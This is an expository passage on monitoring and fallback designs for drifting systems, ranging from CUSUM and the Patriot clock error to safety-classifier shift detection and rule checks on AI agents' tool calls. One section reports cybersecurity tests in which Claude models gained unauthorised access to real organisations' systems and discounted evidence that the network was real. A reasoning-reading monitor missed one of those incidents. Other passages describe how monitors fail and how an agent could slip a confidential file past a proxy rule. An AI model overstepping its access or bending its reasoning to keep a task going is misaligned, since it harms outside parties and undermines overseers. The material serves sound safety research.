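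Suppose a fault shifts a car's readings by 0.1 standard deviations and will carry the car out of its recoverable region in 60 seconds. CUSUM needs about 276 seconds to detect the shift if it is set to raise one false alarm per million cycles. Accepting a false alarm every 100 seconds cuts the delay to 138 seconds, which is still too long. Since CUSUM is close to the best possible test for these readings, the engineer needs a better sensor or a larger margin.

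The time left can also shrink because the recoverable region shrinks. As brake pads wear and the deceleration falls from 6 to 5 m/s², the braking distance at 20 m/s grows from 33.3 to 40 m. A car travelling at that speed 36 m from an obstacle is inside the region with new pads but outside it with worn ones.

### Experiments with simulated robots

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, tested gradual drift on four simulated walking robots. Each robot had a controller trained by trial and error and a neural network that predicted the next sensor readings from the current readings and action. Hong treated a rise in the network's prediction error as the sign of trouble. Each run lasted up to 1,000 steps, and from step 300 Hong added a growing error to the robot's velocity readings. The error had one of 16 intensities, from 0.0001 to 0.5 per step, and Hong did 80 runs for each combination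 of settings.

Hong compared three kinds of detector. One tracked a moving average of the prediction error, one tracked its variance over 50 steps, and one looked for errors above a high percentile of the normal range. For all three, the detection rate rose steeply from almost zero to almost 100% as the intensity increased. The intensity at which this rise occurred depended on the detector and the robot. For the two-legged HalfCheetah, it was between 0.0003 and 0.004, depending on the detector's settings. Larger and more accurate prediction networks made almost no difference.

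Hong also tested an error that rose and fell in a regular wave every 100 steps. No detector detected it at any intensity. At an intensity of 0.01 in HalfCheetah, the steadily growing error multiplied the power of the prediction-error signal by about 200, while the wave left it at about 0.8 times the normal level. Hong attributes this to positive and negative errors canceling out over each cycle.

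That explanation is doubtful, because the signal is a squared error, so positive and negative errors do not cancel. The wave changes slowly, so the current and next readings contain almost the same error. This may be why the network's prediction still fits, as in the tank's pairwise check. The comparison is also uneven, because after 700 steps the growing error at intensity 0.01 has reached 7, while the wave at the same intensity never exceeds 0.01. Even the strongest wave, at 0.5, is only as large as a growing error of 0.0007 becomes by the end of a run, and some of the detectors missed growing errors of that size too.

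At a drift intensity of 0.05, the one-legged Hopper fell on average 25 steps after the drift began, and no detector raised an alarm because the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Weaker drift was too faint to detect, while very strong drift triggered an alarm before the fall. Hopper is unusually fragile and fell in about half of the runs even with almost no drift. HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant did not fall before an alarm in this way.

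In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on nine faults in LunarLander, a simulated Moon landing. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs and tested each fault in 20 runs of up to 500 steps. The gradual-drift test imitates mechanical wear. From step 166, the spacecraft's responses became steadily more exaggerated for 200 steps, then stayed at that level.

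A group of neural networks that predicted the spacecraft's motion gave the scores that best separated the drift from normal operation. The score was higher during the fault than at the same moment of a normal run in about 87% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. But the alarm came on average 326 steps after the drift began, out of a possible 334. Runs without an alarm counted as 334, so in many runs it probably never fired. This happened because the alarm threshold was set to the highest score in a set of normal test data. Lowering it enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps would also have flagged 49% of the normal ones.

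The fastest detector, which used statistics such as averages and slopes over a short window, took 81 steps to detect the drift, which by then had reached about 40% of its final size. It ranked about 80% of pairs correctly. Mittag and colleagues conclude that ranking and alarm timing are separate qualities, and that an engineer has to decide which matters more.

### The disagreement about CUSUM

CUSUM did badly in both studies. Hong reports a false-positive rate above 95% when there was no drift. In LunarLander, CUSUM came last on average over the nine faults, ranking only 49.5% of pairs correctly. With a threshold that caught 95% of the faulty steps, it also flagged 81% of the normal ones.

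Hong disagrees with Mittag and colleagues about whether this was to be expected. Hong calls CUSUM fundamentally unsuited to prediction errors, because it assumes that normal noise has a constant distribution, while a network's errors vary with what the robot is doing. Mittag and colleagues expected the gradual-drift test they designed to favour methods such as CUSUM. They still describe CUSUM as suited in principle to lasting changes, and attribute their surprising results to calibration and to scores that change during a normal run.

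A simple calculation supports Hong's diagnosis. Suppose CUSUM is tuned to a shift of 1, and the prediction error averages 0.6 standard deviations above its reference value during a normal manoeuvre. Each step then adds 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 on average, and the score reaches the one-in-a-million threshold of 13.8 after about 138 steps. In LunarLander, CUSUM's score also tended to be higher late in normal runs than early on.

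But this objection applies to a particular signal, not to cumulative tests in general. The tank has an explicit model, and if that model is accurate, the differences between prediction and reading are only sensor noise. CUSUM's theory fits that case well. For a learned model, an engineer would first have to establish what error is normal in each situation. Two simulators and a handful of tasks are also too little evidence to show how often this is possible.

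### Monitors that adjust themselves

If normal behaviour changes over time, the obvious repair is a monitor that keeps adjusting its own threshold. Atarmla studies a common design. At each step, the monitor raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold q, and then updates the threshold:

q ← q + η(e − α)

Here e is 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise, α is the intended alarm rate, and η sets the speed of adjustment. Each alarm raises the threshold and each quiet step lowers it slightly, so the long-run alarm rate stays near α for almost any input. A fault therefore shows only as an alarm rate above α.

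If a fault suddenly raises the score by δ and the score stays there, the monitor gives about δ/η extra alarms and then returns to its normal rate α, even though the fault is still present. If the score rises steadily by c per step, the alarm rate settles at α + c/η, however high the score gets. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a sudden rise of 2 standard deviations produces about 40 extra alarms, and a steady rise of 0.002 standard deviations per step increases the alarm rate from 10% to 14%. In one of Atarmla's simulations, a sudden fault of 4 standard deviations temporarily raised the alarm rate to 26%, but a slow fault that reached 8 standard deviations never raised it above 14%.

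A second detector can monitor the alarm rate itself. Each alarm makes the next one less likely, so the rate fluctuates much less than it would if alarms were independent. Atarmla compared two detectors over windows of 800 steps, one using the usual fluctuation formula for independent events and the other using the correct fluctuation. Neither gave a false alarm in 40 runs. When a drift raised the alarm rate from 10% to 11.2%, the detector using the correct fluctuation detected it in all 40 runs, and the other detected it in none.

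This doesn't help with a drift that the designers have declared normal, so the speed of adjustment is a safety decision. Atarmla recommends that anyone certifying such a monitor report the drift it tolerates and the faults that this tolerance hides, alongside its false-alarm rate. Hong's detectors compared the prediction error with a fixed baseline recorded before the drift began, so Atarmla is not quite right to interpret Hong's undetected drifts as an example of the same mechanism.

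### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot had no formal proof, but its tracking depended on an assumption about its surroundings that nobody monitored. According to the US General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the system's designers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, and to operate for only a few hours at one location.

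After the Patriot detected a possible Scud, its computer calculated where the missile should appear next, and its radar then processed only signals from that area, called the range gate. The calculation used the missile's speed and the time since the system had started. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count into seconds with only 24 bits of precision. GAO's figures imply an error of about a ten-millionth of a second for each tenth of a second counted. The total error grew in proportion to the running time and shifted the range gate accordingly.

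| Hours of continuous operation | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 m |

After about 20 hours, the shift reached half of the range gate, and the system could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Patriot Project Office received Israeli data that showed a 20% shift in the range gate after eight hours. A proportional shift would reach 50% after 20 hours, but Army officials did not calculate this because they assumed other users were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February, they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but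 did not give a number of hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Recorded data might have revealed the problem sooner. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders did not use external recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, which is how the Army learned of the shift.

A check on successive clock readings would have found nothing, since each was off by almost the same amount as the last. But the computer already counted its own running time, so a monitor could have caught the problem simply by comparing that count with a limit of, say, eight hours. Operators could then have restarted the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have limited the shift to about 55 m and put the system out of action for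 about 0.3% of the time.

### Larger margins

A larger margin delays failure but cannot cover unlimited drift. If the tank had only the pairwise check, its margin would have to cover 2Δ(n + 1). For 1,000 cycles, that is about 40 litres, but the tank holds one litre. Mitsch and Platzer note that such margins would prevent a mobile system from moving.

The history check makes a fixed margin workable if the model doesn't permit the drift. If the model permits a leak of 0.01 litres per cycle, doubling the tank's margin to 0.20 litres only postpones the danger from cycle 10 to cycle 20. The delay helps if something else will detect or correct the error before then.

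### Restricting operation in stages

A full switch to the fallback is disruptive, so engineers set a high threshold for it. A false alarm is less disruptive if it only triggers a mild restriction, such as a lower speed limit, so the restriction can have a lower threshold. With CUSUM, a restriction that tolerates one false alarm per 1,000 cycles has a threshold of 6.9, compared with 13.8 for the fallback. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, the restriction starts after about 1,380 cycles and the fallback takes over after about 2,760. If the lower speed also slows the drift or enlarges the margin, there is more time to switch to the fallback.

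*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) tests graded responses on an image classifier whose input changes either suddenly or gradually. Its controller can order extra checks of the classifier's answers or corrective action, such as retraining. It detected the sudden change after 15 steps and the gradual one after 19. Recovery took longer after the gradual change, 72 steps compared with 58, because the evidence built up slowly and the controller increased its checks and corrections later. The lowest accuracy was almost the same, 82% for the sudden change and 81% for the gradual one. An image classifier can tolerate a delay of this size, but Hopper had only 25 steps before it fell.

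Staged restrictions still need evidence to trigger them. With the permitted leak, the tank's readings fit the model at every cycle, so the history check would not trigger the first restriction even at a very low threshold.

### Scheduled revalidation

Engineers can catch drift that a monitor can't detect by checking the assumption on a schedule. For the tank, somebody could compare the sensor's reading with a mark on the wall. This distinguishes a leak from a faulty sensor because the mark shows the water level independently of the sensor.

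The schedule follows from the margin and the fastest drift the engineers consider possible. Suppose each comparison leaves the sensor accurate to within 0.02 litres and it can then drift by 0.01 per cycle. A margin of 0.10 is used up after

(0.10 − 0.02) / 0.01 = 8 cycles

so the next comparison has to come by cycle 7. Larger margins allow longer intervals, and the monitor can count the cycles and hand control to the fallback if a comparison is overdue. A limit of this kind, with a number attached, is what the message to the Patriot's users lacked.

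Revalidation interrupts the work and requires a reference that doesn't drift with the sensor. It also relies on an assumed maximum drift rate. If the tank's sensor drifts by 0.02 litres per cycle instead of 0.01, the margin is gone at cycle 4, three cycles before anyone looks at the mark.

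## Monitoring and fallback for learned and open-ended AI systems

A mark on the wall can reveal that a sensor has drifted because we know what the sensor should measure. It is much harder to specify what a large AI model's surroundings should look like. The neural networks in the Simplex systems described earlier controlled machines with known equations, such as a pendulum or a rover. A software agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as an email program or a database. There are no known equations for the people, companies and other programs that its actions affect.

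### Two proposals

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes holding powerful AI systems to standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or at least proves an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

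The world model plays the role of the assumption A in a contract. Dalrymple and colleagues expect some of its assumptions to hold only part of the time, so they want the relevant parts of the model to be checkable during operation. Their clearest example is a self-driving car with two specifications. The full one applies in listed scenarios, and a smaller one, with only the core safety rules, applies everywhere else. Monitors check whether the car is still in a listed scenario, and a backup system takes over when the car leaves it, or earlier if possible.

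The backup has its own world model, with weaker assumptions. For the braking car, the backup would be verified for wet roads and would take over at the 70 m threshold.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, the October 2026 research agenda mentioned earlier, focuses on machines that contain foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. It recommends that such a model never control the machine directly. Instead, the model should turn camera images and instructions into an explicit description of objects and their relations, which ordinary software can check. Each learned component gets a contract that lists its assumptions, such as sensor quality and response time, and the component must output "unknown" when those assumptions fail. A Simplex design surrounds these components, with a monitor and a verified safe controller that can brake,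 hover or abort.

The agenda also describes the limits of this design. Some verified properties depend on hidden states or future behaviour, so no monitor can check them directly. Engineers often have to find alarm thresholds by testing, which provides evidence but no guarantee that the thresholds are adequate. An explicit description can also be wrong, for example if the model leaves out a pedestrian.

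### What has followed

Dalrymple has directed a programme on guaranteed safe AI at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million in funding. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields behind a "gatekeeper" that checks it mathematically. ARIA has since moved £18 million away from training specialised AI. ARIA (2025) explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so improving modelling and verification tools now seemed a better investment than training special models to use them. The current goal is for teams of AI agents to model and verify critical software and machinery.

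The company MSBAI has built something closer to a working gatekeeper for engineering tasks. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks every consequential action against hard limits, and a validated physics program makes the final decision. They argue that a learned model's confidence can't replace the independent check, because the model can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

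In Grosvenor and colleagues' airflow simulations of unfamiliar aircraft shapes, the share of runs that reached a stable solution rose from under 1% to 74% over 100 cases. This shows that the system is useful, but it does not measure how often its rules engine would stop a dangerous action. They describe some of their applications as less mature than others, and several parts of the one for controlling a small nuclear reactor are still at the research stage.

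### Assumptions that few people formalise

Designers of AI systems routinely assume that inputs resemble the calibration data, that tools behave as documented, and that a test network has no connection to the outside world. Few write these assumptions down in a form a program could check. The table gives one possible version of each.

| Assumption | A condition that a monitor could check | What the monitor would miss |
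|---|---|---|
| Inputs resemble the calibration data | The latest 100 scores from a classifier are distributed like the reference scores | Wrong answers with ordinary scores |
| Tools behave as documented | Every reply has the documented format and range | A well-formed reply with false content |
| The test network is isolated | Attempts to connect to a set of outside addresses all fail | A route that the monitor does not try |

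Each condition is weaker than the assumption it stands for, so an alarm is good evidence that the assumption has been violated. The absence of an alarm is little evidence that the assumption holds, as with the GPS monitor that accepted a file without line breaks.

### A test network that was not isolated

The third assumption failed in cybersecurity tests of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. The tests involved no formal proof, but their safety depended on an environment assumption. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in tests built by one outside partner. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

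Running the models without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, which is standard practice in such tests, also seemed acceptable because the network was assumed to be isolated. That assumption was false, so the tests had neither isolation nor safeguards. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred on a properly isolated network.

The models received evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic examined this most closely for Claude Mythos 5, whose behaviour it found most worrying. It showed each tool output from the run in isolation to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's written reasoning clearly treated an output as a sign of a real system only three times, for about 1% of its actions. It treated the output as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and didn't address the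 question in the rest.

A sufficiently elaborate simulation could produce any output, so no observation can contradict this explanation. The water tank model had the same problem when it allowed a leak that could account for every reading. But here the evidence distinguished the two possibilities fairly well when the AI model examined it piece by piece. Anthropic concludes that the AI model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

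Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have detected the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that can block actions as they happen detected them reliably. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. It had relied on the system it was checking for information about the environment. A small program could check the environment before every test, without relying on a model's reasoning, by trying to reach a public address from inside the test network.

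Detection was also slow. In August, Anthropic found an incident from January 2026 that its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed.

### Detecting unusual inputs

Many AI services pass each request through a safety classifier, a smaller model that estimates the probability that the request is harmful. If the requests change, the classifier may become less accurate unnoticed, because nobody labels live requests with the correct answer. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a way to monitor for such changes without labels.

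The monitor stores a reference set of scores from normal operation and compares it with the latest w scores. Let F_ref(x) be the share of reference scores that are at most x, and F_w(x) the same share for the latest scores. The monitor calculates the largest gap between them,

D = max |F_w(x) − F_ref(x)|

which statisticians call the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. It raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold, which Leong set using 50 streams of inputs without any change.

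Suppose w = 100 and the threshold is 0.3. If every new score is higher than every reference score, D reaches the threshold after about 30 new inputs. If the largest difference between the new and old distributions at any x is 0.5, it takes about 60. If the largest difference is 0.2, the average D stays below the threshold even when the window contains only new inputs, and only chance fluctuations can trigger an alarm.

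Leong ran 800 tests, combining four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window lengths and 20 random repetitions. In 86.8% of them, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. With a window of 100, the average delay before the alarm was about 40 inputs. On traffic as varied as a real service receives, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on similar traffic.

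The reference inputs were harmless and most of the changed ones were harmful, so even a classifier working perfectly would have produced a large shift in scores. Leong points out that the tests measure detection of this constructed shift, not of any loss in accuracy. A classifier that began giving low scores to harmful requests might not trigger an alarm, because those scores would look like the reference scores.

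Leong also tried to correct the classifier's error estimates after an alarm by giving more weight to calibration examples that resembled the new inputs. For three of the four classifiers, this failed without warning. The program that measured resemblance could separate old inputs from new ones perfectly, so every calibration example got the same minimum weight and the correction had no effect. Simplifying the data first helped in the cases Leong measured, but those covered only one kind of change.

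Monitors that are themselves reasoning models can also fail by using up their output limit on hidden reasoning before they give a score. With a limit of 16 tokens (short pieces of text), three models gave no valid score in 100 attempts each, and the surrounding software treated the empty answers as a default score. The software should at least treat a missing answer as "not yet known".

### Warning signs inside a robot's model

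A robot's monitor must warn of failure early enough for a fallback to act. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, looked for signs of coming failure in the internal activity of OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They tested it on five simulated tasks, with 20 attempts at each task for each type of image. The robot succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts with normal images and in 17 of 100 with a black rectangle over part of the picture.

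Mahato and Ren recorded the activity of one layer at every step and trained a linear classifier to recognise the steps just before a failure. In failed attempts with the black rectangle, the best version ranked a step from the last 15 before the failure above an earlier step 97% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A comparison method, which measured how much the robot's actions varied when the image changed slightly, did no better than guessing.

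The classifier did much worse on a disturbance it had not been trained on. The figure fell to 69% when the image shifted horizontally or vertically. Changing the colours caused no failures, so it could not test the monitor.

Good ranking also did not produce a usable alarm. When the threshold was set so that 95% of normal steps stayed below it, the monitor gave an average of 3.3 warnings per attempt with normal images. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since the robot also failed many normal attempts, but a fallback that interrupted the robot three times per task would leave it little time to work.

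Training and testing used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the classifier may partly have recognised familiar situations. Mahato and Ren did not test new situations, a supervisor that acts on the warnings, or a verified fallback. Their results show that the model contains information about coming failures, but not that this information is reliable enough for a switching rule.

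### Enforcing rules on an agent's actions

Monitors can be much more exact when they check what an agent does instead of estimating whether its model is reliable. An agent acts through tool calls, and a program can inspect each call before it takes effect, much as ModelPlex's controller monitor inspects a command. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes two such systems from 2025. AgentSpec lets developers write rules for tool use, and Progent intercepts each call and checks its arguments against a policy. *CaMeLoT* itself checks an agent's whole plan before the first action.

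Some rules depend on what the agent did earlier. Sending an email to a customer is normally harmless, but a company may want to forbid it once the agent has read a confidential file. A rule that applies to one call at a time can't express this, so *VIGIL* (2026) evaluates rules over the entire sequence of calls. It makes each decision with one query to an automatic solver, which also identifies the call that broke the rule.

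Other rules involve amounts and deadlines. For example, a person must have approved any payment above £1,000 within the previous hour:

pay(p, a) ∧ a > 1000 → ◆[0, 60 min] approve(p)

Here p is the payment, a is the amount, and ◆ means "at some time in the past", within the limits in brackets. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies a logic of this kind to recorded runs from two agent-security benchmarks, using an existing monitoring program called MonPoly. Its main finding is that the value of such monitoring depends as much on what the recordings contain as on what the logic can express. If a recording shows that the agent made a payment but leaves out the amount, the monitor can't evaluate the rule above.

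*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, notes that simple logics about the past can require an alarm within a fixed number of steps, but have no natural way to limit the rate of false alarms over time. It also describes TemporalGuard, which applies such a logic to conversations. TemporalGuard must first convert each message into statements that are true or false, such as "the user asked for medical advice". An error in that conversion leads to a wrong verdict, even though the logic is exact.

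These systems can guarantee only that the agent's recorded actions obey the written rules. This guarantee carries over to the real world under three assumptions: every action passes through the monitor, the record contains the facts that the rules mention, and the tools work as described. Suppose the agent can run scripts, and one script reads a confidential file and emails it. If the record shows only "run script", the monitor will not apply any rule about emails.

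Within those limits, enforcing rules has a clear advantage over asking a second language model to judge each action. The second model may be right most of the time, but it can't give a deterministic guarantee, as *CaMeLoT* points out.

### Actions that cannot be undone

The fallback for an agent is often to stop it, which is safe only while the system is in the recoverable region. Suppose the unsafe states are those in which a confidential file has left the company. Stopping the agent before it sends the message containing the file keeps the file inside, but no command can retrieve it afterwards. A check is therefore useful only after the agent decides to send the message and before the message is sent.

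This is the one-step look-ahead of Simplex, and it requires predicting what the action will lead to. The equations of motion provide that prediction for a car, but the effect of a message depends on who reads it and what they do next. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, where even deciding whether advice is harmful would take a very detailed model of the world.

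Designers can replace "harm" with something easier to check, such as "a file marked confidential is sent to an outside address". Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a substitute may stop matching harm when a capable system optimises against it. For example, an agent that needs to get information to a customer might summarise the confidential file in a new, unmarked document and send that.

A delay can make some actions temporarily reversible. If messages wait in an outbox for an hour, the system can cancel them during that time, but the alarm must come before the hour ends. A detection delay of 40 inputs, like that of Leong's monitor, is short enough if one input arrives each minute, but too long if one arrives every two minutes.

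*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that robots only partly observe the results of their actions, that resetting a physical system is costly, and that some outcomes are irreversible. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds that a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or in contact with a person may cause harm by stopping at once. It may instead need to move to the state of lowest risk, which differs from task to task. Software agents can also cause harm by stopping partway through a task. An agent that stops after taking money from one account but before adding it to another leaves the money missing, unless the bank's software treats the two steps as one.

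One of the models in Anthropic's tests stopped when it concluded that the internet was real, but by then it had already entered outside accounts. When Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued, so the original stop may have been luck.

### Narrow tasks and open-ended ones

Grosvenor and colleagues think designers can apply this protection now wherever validated physics can decide what is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues list narrow goals that need no elaborate world model, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* suggests starting with tasks whose results a program can check independently, such as translating code, before moving to whole machines. In all these cases, someone can write down both the rule and the relevant part of the environment.

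The same agenda describes full verification of general-purpose models as "technically remote" and many open-ended tasks as hard even to specify. Unlike the self-driving car, an agent that manages someone's correspondence has no list of scenarios against which a monitor could check its current situation.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. But an accurate model inside an AI system is of little use to a verifier unless people can extract and check it, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable.

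Their other reply is that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality over n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 1/10,000, that is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000. An engineer can estimate ε for a machine by testing the machine in the conditions where it will operate, but nobody has a sound way to set ε for an agent that deals with strangers on the internet.

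The model does not need such estimates if it allows people to behave in any way within a stated set, just as the ground robot's proof allowed pedestrians any speed up to V. The set must be small enough that some of the agent's actions are provably safe. If it includes every possible reaction to a message, no message is provably safe, just as no command was safe for the water tank without a deviation bound.
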